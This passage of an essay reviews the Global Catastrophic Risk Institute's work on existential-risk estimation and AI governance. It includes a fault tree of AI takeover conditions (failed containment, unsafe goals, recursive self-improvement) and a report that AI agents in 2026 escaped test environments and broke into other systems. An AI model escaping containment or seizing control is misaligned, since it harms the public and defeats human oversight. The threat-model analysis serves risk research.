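Here P₁ is the probability of the initial event, such as a nuclear war, and P₂ is the probability that its severity reaches the *severity threshold*, the level of harm above which a catastrophe counts as existential. For this purpose, Baum followed Beard and colleagues in setting the threshold at the collapse of civilisation. The two probabilities need different research because P₁ depends on how wars or collisions start, whereas P₂ depends largely on how well the survivors cope.

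Suppose that some type of catastrophe occurs at a rate of 0.001 a year and has a 10% chance of passing the threshold.

- Rate of existential catastrophe: 0.001 × 0.1 = 0.0001 a year
- Probability within a century: 1 − exp(−0.0001 × 100) ≈ 1%

The initial event has a 9.5% probability within the century. If an analyst chose a higher threshold, one that only 1% of such events would pass instead of 10%, the existential probability would fall to 0.1%, though the event would be just as likely. Two people can therefore agree on everything about the hazard and still publish figures that differ tenfold. Someone who considered the two thresholds equally likely to be right would use the average pass rate, 5.5%, and get about 0.55% per century.

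Baum also discussed slow catastrophes and simultaneous ones, both of which complicate the calculation. Climate change has no single starting date, and people can respond while it unfolds, so the initial event is hard to separate from its aftermath. Baum later argued, in *Climate Change, Uncertainty, and Global Catastrophic Risk* (2024), that some earlier research had understated the case for counting climate change as a global catastrophic risk. Simultaneous disasters can together pass a threshold that neither would reach alone. An analyst who adds up separate estimates for nuclear war and geoengineering will miss the double catastrophe in which war interrupts the geoengineering that was cooling the planet.

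Baum concluded that easier methods generally give poorer results. The ratings above mostly fit that pattern, since the most rigorous method is also the hardest to use. Weighted opinions are an exception because they are difficult to collect and still score badly. In practice, a small institute cannot expect to get a good estimate with little effort.

Baum argued that estimates should help somebody make a real decision, and that only some decisions require a probability. *The Challenge of Analyzing Global Catastrophic Risks* (Baum, 2019) gives the example of switching off the light when leaving a room. This slightly reduces global warming, saves money and takes almost no effort, so nobody needs a calculation. Restricting advanced AI is a harder choice because any reduction in risk would mean giving up some of AI's benefits, so a decision-maker needs at least a rough idea of the size of each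 effect.

In *Existential Risk Assessment*, their reply to Baum, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) broadly agreed with him but raised three points. First, terms such as "existential catastrophe" can be value judgements as well as descriptions. For instance, observers might agree that governments had collapsed but disagree about whether humanity's prospects were now drastically worse. Second, they accepted the tradeoff between rigour and ease but thought the field could easily improve on both. For example, their review had already noted that a few hours of training with free tools can teach most people to judge their own uncertainty reliably, yet few of those who publish estimates report having done it. Third, they thought that the kind of claim a researcher should make depends on the context. The second point seems right for AI in particular, where many figures come from people who never explained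 how they reached them.

### A fault tree for superintelligence

Expert opinion about the risk of an AI catastrophe is easier to examine when experts divide it into parts. Barrett and Baum (2016) did this in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* using a fault tree, the method they had used for false alarms of nuclear attack. The tree has six main conditions, all of which must hold for the catastrophe to occur.

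1. Superintelligence from an AI takeoff is possible. In a *takeoff*, an AI creates a more intelligent successor, which creates another, and so on. Some researchers doubt that people could ever build an AI with human-level intelligence, or that such an AI could improve itself this far.
2. People create a *seed AI*, a system able to start the takeoff. It might match humans at everything, or it might be worse than humans at most tasks but very good at AI research. It might also be a digital copy of a human brain, which would require scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model and running the model.
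3. Containment fails, and the superintelligence gains enough of an advantage to dominate the world. Developers might have tried to limit the takeoff, cut the AI off from the outside world, or use other AIs to restrain it.
4. Human attempts to make the AI's goals safe fail. Some researchers wanted a mathematical proof of safety before launch. Others preferred to train the AI during takeoff, somewhat as parents raise a child, but this works only if the takeoff is slow.
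5. The AI does not make its own goals safe. A few writers have suggested that a sufficiently intelligent mind would become cooperative. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that almost any simple goal could be dangerous, and that an AI built to play chess might seize the world's resources to play better.
6. Nothing deters the AI from acting on unsafe goals. Bostrom thought that nobody could deter a superintelligence that already had a decisive advantage.

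The first three conditions give the AI the power to cause a catastrophe, and the other three lead it to use that power harmfully. Barrett and Baum assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the quantities too uncertain to estimate without much more research.

Even so, the tree helps find ways to intervene. Preventing any one of the six conditions prevents this kind of catastrophe. A review board could stop a dangerous project before it builds a seed AI, or require containment if the project goes ahead. Research on safe goals affects the fourth condition. Barrett and Baum divided that condition into three approaches to safety, five ways for each to fail and two periods when the failure could happen, which makes 30 places where more research might help.

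Barrett and Baum were also uncertain about the structure of the tree. Developers might build four kinds of safety measure into a seed AI: safe goals, goals that stay stable, openness to later training, and anything else that works. Nobody knew whether one successful measure would be enough or whether all four had to succeed, so they marked that point "AND/OR?". If each measure had an independent 50% chance of failing, safety would fail 6% of the time if one success were enough and 94% of the time if all four were needed. Research that settled this question could matter more than better estimates for the individual measures.

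Assigning a probability to each condition in the tree would give a total probability, but small differences of opinion would multiply. An expert who gave each of the six conditions an 80% chance, assuming that the earlier ones held, would get a total of 26%. One who gave each a 50% chance would get 1.6%. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier conditions held because the conditions affect one another. For example, a very fast takeoff makes containment harder and leaves no time to correct the AI's goals. Beard and colleagues pointed out that Bayesian networks handle such links much better than fault trees do.

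A tree can also show where experts disagree. If two experts give the same answers for five conditions but put the chance that an AI fails to make its own goals safe at 90% and 10%, their totals will differ by a factor of nine, and they will know that further argument about containment or takeoff speed cannot close the gap. Baum, Barrett and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy used the method this way in their 2017 paper, *Modeling and interpreting expert disagreement about artificial superintelligence*. The review by Beard and colleagues lists the paper as its example of a fault tree for AI and also counts it among the AI sources that relied at least partly on opinion, so the tree organised the experts' judgements without replacing them.

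Beard and colleagues recommended more structured ways of collecting those judgements for AI, such as Delphi studies, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. This should expose weak reasoning, though it cannot provide knowledge that none of the experts has. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), analyses of catastrophic AI risk are still difficult to use directly for choosing between safety measures or setting limits on acceptable risk.

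Barrett and Baum's tree covers only an AI that repeatedly improves itself, becomes superintelligent and seizes control. It leaves out other dangers, such as a government using a weaker AI to design a biological weapon, or a faulty AI in a nuclear warning system. For the model, Barrett and Baum also assumed that losing control to a superintelligence is not catastrophic in itself, which many people would dispute. A low probability from this tree would therefore not mean that the total risk from AI was low.

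### Takeover by large language models

The tree described a hypothetical machine. By 2023, there was heated public debate about whether existing systems, the large language models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, could cause an *AI takeover catastrophe*, in which an AI system gains control of the world and uses that control harmfully. GCRI presented Baum's *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models* (2024) as a careful analysis of this concern.

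Baum used a seven-part framework to compare the characteristics an AI might need for a takeover with those of language models in 2024. The models fell short on all seven parts. This approach requires less guesswork than estimating six conditional probabilities, because researchers can test a model that exists. However, the result applies only to the models tested. Companies have since replaced them several times with far more capable ones, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest. The framework would be more useful if researchers applied it regularly and tracked how fast the shortfall on each part is shrinking.

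In April 2025, Baum returned to the subject in *Parsing AI risk in early 2025*. He observed that expert opinion had diverged sharply, and he was sceptical of the more alarming views because of the "bags of heuristics" theory, which holds that a language model works by combining many separate rules of thumb. If so, it may lack the general understanding that a takeover would require. The theory makes it reasonable to doubt the alarming views, but it is weak support for dismissing them, because nobody knows how much a large enough collection of such rules can do. Advances since then have made the theory even less reassuring.

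His next assessment, *AI risk and strategy, early 2026*, appeared in April 2026 and described the past year's progress as mixed. In July he published a commentary on recent AI cybersecurity incidents and the US policy response. Baum wrote on his website in 2026 that his analysis found an imminent takeover by language models unlikely, but with "some worrying uncertainty". His conclusion has stayed roughly the same since 2024, though the evidence he discusses is now the behaviour of current machines rather than theories about future ones.

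In the summer of 2026, AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision, escaped their test environments and broke into other computer systems. None of them came near world domination, so these incidents would not count as containment failures in Barrett and Baum's sense, but they make it harder to assume that developers can reliably confine a more capable system. Analysts also now have early steps toward catastrophe to count, which they lacked in 2016. GCRI counted such steps for nuclear war, and analysts of AI will face the same difficulty in judging how close each incident came to disaster.

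## What did GCRI think AI governance could learn from other global risks?

GCRI turned to history to learn how to make governments and companies prevent catastrophes, which estimating their probability does not show. The institute works mainly on the social and governance side of AI and draws on insights from climate change, nuclear weapons and other subjects, as GCRI's *Artificial Intelligence* explains. Its broadest comparison is a 2022 book chapter by Baum, de Neufville, Barrett and GCRI's senior adviser Gary Ackerman, published seven months before ChatGPT came out. *Lessons for artificial intelligence from other global risks* compares AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. The chapter seems to have had little academic influence, since the State University of New York's research database lists only two citations to it.

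### Biotechnology and the power to pause

Biotechnology and AI are both risky technologies with many beneficial uses, so in its summary of the chapter, GCRI treats past controversies over biotechnology as a guide to how controversies over AI could develop. The most famous biotechnology controversy began in the early 1970s, when scientists learned to combine DNA from different organisms and some feared that modified microbes could cause cancer in people.

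Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a report for the research organisation RAND, wrote that many leading scientists then stopped their own experiments, a committee called for a voluntary worldwide moratorium, and university and industry laboratories observed it. In 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California, including lawyers, journalists, officials and five Soviet scientists. They agreed that research should continue under specific restrictions, and later US guidelines reflected their recommendations.

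The controversy over gain-of-function research, which can make a virus more transmissible or more dangerous, has been much harder to settle. The US government stopped funding some of these experiments in 2014 and allowed them again in 2017 under a new review process, but scientists still disagree about them, including about the rough size of the risk. Their estimates for influenza differed by a factor of ten million.

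AI looks more like the second case. The Asilomar scientists were a small community discussing a narrow technical question, and Vermeer found broad agreement among them that the risks were real. AI researchers have no such agreement, and their employers are competing for an enormous market. When the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, called for a pause in 2023, even many of the signatories ignored it. Restraint has weakened in biology too. In 2018, a scientist in China announced the first babies with edited genomes, in violation of Chinese regulations. Other researchers had known about the work and had not stopped it.

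Asilomar can also be criticised as an undemocratic model. The 1975 meeting admitted outsiders, but scientists largely decided which risks the rest of the world would bear. *Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) used the history of biotechnology to criticise the AI principles that the Future of Life Institute named after Asilomar.

### The race for the bomb

GCRI took the first nuclear race as an indication of what an AI race might be like, because major military powers could consider AI as strategically important as nuclear weapons. The United States started its bomb project partly because scientists feared that Germany would build a bomb first. Germany had already surrendered when the United States tested its first bomb in July 1945, but by then the Americans had another use for it, against Japan. An AI race could also continue after the original reason for it was gone.

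Some American policymakers expected to keep a monopoly on nuclear weapons indefinitely, but the Soviet Union tested one in 1949. Vermeer thought a monopoly on the most advanced AI might be equally unrealistic.

AI and nuclear weapons are less alike in how they can be controlled. Governments ran the bomb projects, and a bomb needs rare materials that inspectors can track. President Kennedy predicted that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, yet only ten have ever acquired them. Private companies lead AI development, and anyone who obtains the file containing a model can copy it. Governments can restrict the specialised chips used to train advanced models, but this would stop working if ordinary computers became good enough to train them.

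### When is a catastrophic gamble worth taking?

Before the 1945 nuclear test, some of the physicists worried that the explosion could ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. They considered this extremely unlikely but still recommended further work on the question in their report. In *The Great Downside Dilemma For Risky Emerging Technologies*, Baum (2014) used the test as an early example of a *great downside dilemma*, a decision about whether to use something that would greatly improve life if it worked but could destroy civilisation if it failed.

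Baum compared this to playing Russian roulette for a million dollars. Most people would refuse, but someone who couldn't afford treatment for a serious illness might accept.

He applied the idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that is capable across a wide range of subjects. Suppose that an AGI is equally likely to kill everyone or to double the human population while people live as well as before. If the population is N, the expected population after launch is:

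0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 2N = N

That is the same as without the AGI. If the chance of success were 51%, the expected population would be 1.02N, so anyone who cared only about expected population would accept a 49% chance of extinction for an average gain of 2%. Baum asked whether humanity should take that gamble and left the question open. Many people would say no, which suggests that expected population is a poor guide to this decision.

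His other example includes other risks to humanity. Suppose the AGI still has a 50% chance of killing everyone, but without it humanity has a 60% chance of dying out from something else. If a successful AGI would remove those other risks, launching it raises the chance of survival from 40% to 50%. But if arms control and clean energy could cut the other risks from 60% to 40%, humanity would have a 60% chance of surviving without the AGI and should not launch it. Baum thought that reducing emissions and poverty might also reduce the risk from AI, because people in less desperate circumstances have less reason to gamble.

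In 1974, astronomers in Puerto Rico sent a radio message towards stars 25,000 light years away without knowing whether contact with aliens would help or harm humanity. That gamble will take a very long time to resolve, since no reply could arrive for about 50,000 years. Other technologies, such as nuclear fusion power, promise large benefits without a comparable danger, and Baum thought fusion research was worth its cost even though it might never succeed.

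His calculations assume that civilisation is a single actor that can choose not to launch, but in a race nobody decides for everyone. A company that expects its rival to launch within a year may see little safety in waiting, even if both would prefer that neither launched.

### Companies that profit from doubt

Global warming and AI risk both come partly from powerful companies pursuing profit. Exxon's scientists were studying the warming effect of fossil fuels by the late 1970s, yet for years afterwards the company publicly emphasised how uncertain the science was. GCRI thought AI companies could also try to play down the danger of their technology, as the fossil fuel industry had.

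Baum had examined that possibility in *Superintelligence skepticism as a political tool* (2018). People may doubt that anyone will ever build a superintelligence, that it would be dangerous, or that the subject deserves attention now. Baum thought most of this doubt was honest, but that companies could exploit it to avoid regulation, as the tobacco industry had exploited doubts about the harm from smoking. A company using this strategy can delay new rules by making the question look unsettled, without having to prove that its product is safe.

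A sceptic can be sincere and correct and still be useful to a lobbyist. Baum's view that language models are unlikely to take over soon, for example, would suit a company that wanted fewer rules. Knowing who benefits from an argument is a reason to check it carefully, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong.

The comparison with oil companies fails in at least two ways. Billions of people burn fossil fuels, but only a few companies build the most capable AI systems, so regulators have far fewer organisations to watch. Climate scientists could also answer the oil industry with a long record of rising temperatures, and nobody has a similar record for the worst risks from AI.

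### Asteroids and the giggle factor

GCRI chose asteroids because a collision, like an AI catastrophe, could be of the highest severity, and because the subject had a high "giggle factor", meaning that people tended to laugh at it. That changed over time. In 1994, astronomers watched pieces of a comet hit Jupiter and leave dark marks about as wide as the Earth. Four years later, NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of nearby asteroids more than a kilometre across. In 2022, it crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and changed its orbit. GCRI concluded that policymakers can learn to take a risk seriously even if people once laughed at it.

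AI risk, like asteroid risk, is already being taken more seriously. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, backed by experts and public figures, called for reducing that risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But asteroids were an easy case politically, because astronomers can calculate an orbit and show it to a sceptic, and no industry loses money when a government pays for telescopes. Even if everyone took AI risk seriously, powerful companies could still oppose every measure against it.

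### Four lessons, tested on recent events

From these histories, Baum and colleagues drew four general lessons. The tests against events in 2026 are not GCRI's.

*Extreme severity may not be enough to make people act.* Public opinion on AI fits this. In November, Wiblin (2026) wrote in *Feel powerless about AI risk?* that large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia thought AI was advancing dangerously fast but didn't yet consider the issue extremely important. Wiblin was urging readers to get involved, so he had a reason to stress the gap between worry and action. Still, politicians have little to fear from voters who worry about AI but choose candidates on other issues.

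*Incentives and cultural or intellectual background affect how people see a risk, perhaps most strongly when its size is uncertain.* This is a good reason to ask about AI companies' motives, but those motives aren't enough to predict what the companies will say. Self-interest could lead them to play down the danger, yet in September 2026 Common Dreams' *Facing Up to the Existential Risk of Unaligned AI* described mounting warnings from AI companies and their workers. Self-interest could explain the companies' warnings too, since they advertise how powerful the products are and may lead to rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow.

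*Success often depends on support from people who stand to lose.* The campaign against data centres is a counterexample. In July 2026, Baum wrote that public opposition to them was changing policy and hurting AI companies' business models, and the companies had not agreed to that. But blocking a data centre is relatively easy because it needs land, power and permits. The lesson seems much stronger for model testing, where regulators depend on a company's own staff to run the tests honestly and report bad results.

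*Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and the response.* In January 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *85 seconds to disaster, while AI CEOs play chicken* reported that Trump voters in Republican states were pushing back against faster AI development. Two months later, groups that rarely campaign together endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which calls for humans to stay in charge of AI. They included the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main American trade union federation), the Congress of Christian Leaders and Progressive Democrats of America. This supports the lesson, because existing movements took up AI for their own reasons. But signing a declaration commits a group to little, and the coalition could split once it has to choose between particular laws.

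### How does RAND's comparison differ?

Like GCRI's chapter, Vermeer's RAND report covers nuclear technology and genetic engineering, but its other two cases are the Internet and encryption. Vermeer chose these cases because influential people were already proposing to govern AI in similar ways. For instance, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had suggested an international body like the International Atomic Energy Agency. Vermeer compared the technologies on features that affect how well governments can control them.

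| Feature | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, at the time of Asilomar |
| High barriers to developing it | Yes | Falling over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that governments can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The right model for AI depends on how the technology turns out. Vermeer thought parts of the nuclear governance system could work if AI is very dangerous, expensive to develop and dependent on hardware that inspectors can monitor. If the risks are minimal, governments could leave most decisions to private standards bodies, as they did with the Internet. For AI that is dangerous but cheap to develop, he preferred shared norms like those that emerged at Asilomar.

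He used the history of encryption as a warning about trying to control software. In 1979, the US National Security Agency began talking with academics about their research on codes, and the two sides agreed on limited security reviews. The agreement later broke down, partly because businesses felt excluded. The government restricted exports of strong encryption, but determined foreigners got it anyway and American companies lost sales. Some products included deliberately weak "export-grade" encryption, and in 2023 researchers were still finding security holes linked to the practice.

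This history is good evidence for GCRI's point about winning support from those who stand to lose. Vermeer also made a point similar to the lesson on severity. He wrote that speculative or ambiguous risks were unlikely to produce a strong consensus, but thought a serious AI incident might change this.

The main difference is that Vermeer concentrated on what governments can control, while GCRI paid more attention to who might resist control and why. The most obvious comparison missing from RAND's analysis is global warming. The fossil fuel industry shows how leaving low-risk AI to the private sector could go wrong if companies help decide which AI counts as low-risk. Vermeer also set biological weapons aside, whereas GCRI included gain-of-function research, in which the same experiment can produce both benefits and dangers. His framework is more useful for choosing a type of regulation, while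 GCRI's is more useful for anticipating the political conflict over it.

### From advising officials to organising citizens

In 2018, Baum wanted analysts of nuclear war to concentrate on reaching decision-makers. By 2025, he had doubts about that approach. That April, he began a series of articles on democracy and global catastrophic risk. The first was about the decline of public participation in American politics and his own "uncomfortable role" in it. Later articles dealt with government procedure, political corruption and the many Americans who consider the status quo already catastrophic.

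In July 2026, Baum argued that the Trump administration was a major problem, but that many of the difficulties dated back to around the 1970s, when American political culture became more individualistic, more accepting of inequality and less interested in civic life. He thought experts like him had made this worse by giving politically neutral advice directly to officials, which left out ordinary citizens and failed to build the political strength needed to resist officials who made bad decisions. He now wanted to help organise citizens to fight for better policy, with experts helping to inform their demands.

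He cited two campaigns as evidence. In the 1980s, Americans organised for nuclear arms control and better relations with the Soviet Union. He said this helped end the Cold War and may have prevented a large nuclear war. In the 2010s, climate campaigners failed with a narrow insider strategy, then succeeded after they involved the grassroots. He also cited opposition to nuclear power as a case of citizens doing harm, and blamed it on mistaken ideas about the risks of different energy sources.

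It is hard to tell from the nuclear example whether protests lead to arms control. The largest American campaign called for both superpowers to "freeze" the testing, production and deployment of nuclear weapons, and it grew rapidly in the early 1980s as relations between them worsened. In 1987, the superpowers signed a treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles, but by then Mikhail Gorbachev had come to power in Moscow and wanted to reduce military spending. The sociologist David Meyer argued that movements against nuclear weapons are episodic and peak in reaction to changes in world politics, technology and strategy. If so, the same changes could have produced both the protests and the conditions for a treaty, and the protests might have added little.

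Meyer observed in *How to Save the World* (2025) that urgent policy problems do not by themselves get citizens involved, and that earlier nuclear campaigns had attracted attention with overly simple remedies. This is in tension with Baum's hope that technical expertise will guide citizens' demands, because a slogan such as "pause AI" is easier to rally around than a well-designed system of inspections. David Cortright, a peace scholar and campaigner, argued that activists have to address the security problems that lead people to support war. Campaigners against an AI race would similarly need an answer for people who fear that China will win it.

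Baum's account of the climate campaign has some expert support. The Harvard sociologist Theda Skocpol studied the failure of a 2010 Senate bill to cap American greenhouse gas emissions. In a passage quoted by Dr Martin Williams, she concluded that major reforms in the United States need broad democratic mobilisation and do not come mainly from bargains among insiders. But the Breakthrough Institute, an environmental think tank, opposed that kind of bill altogether. According to Democracy Uprising's *Climate of Change*, it thought the best way to make progress on climate policy was not to focus on climate at all.

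The largest American climate law, the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, can support either view. Years of activism had put climate change high on the Democratic Party's agenda, but the law passed after private talks between two senators. It also relied on subsidies, which were easier to present as help for industry. Congress cut back many of those subsidies in 2025.

In June 2026, Baum published a review of how policy campaigns fared with and without significant citizen participation. This is the right comparison, but it is hard to make fairly because people are more likely to join a campaign that already looks as if it might win.
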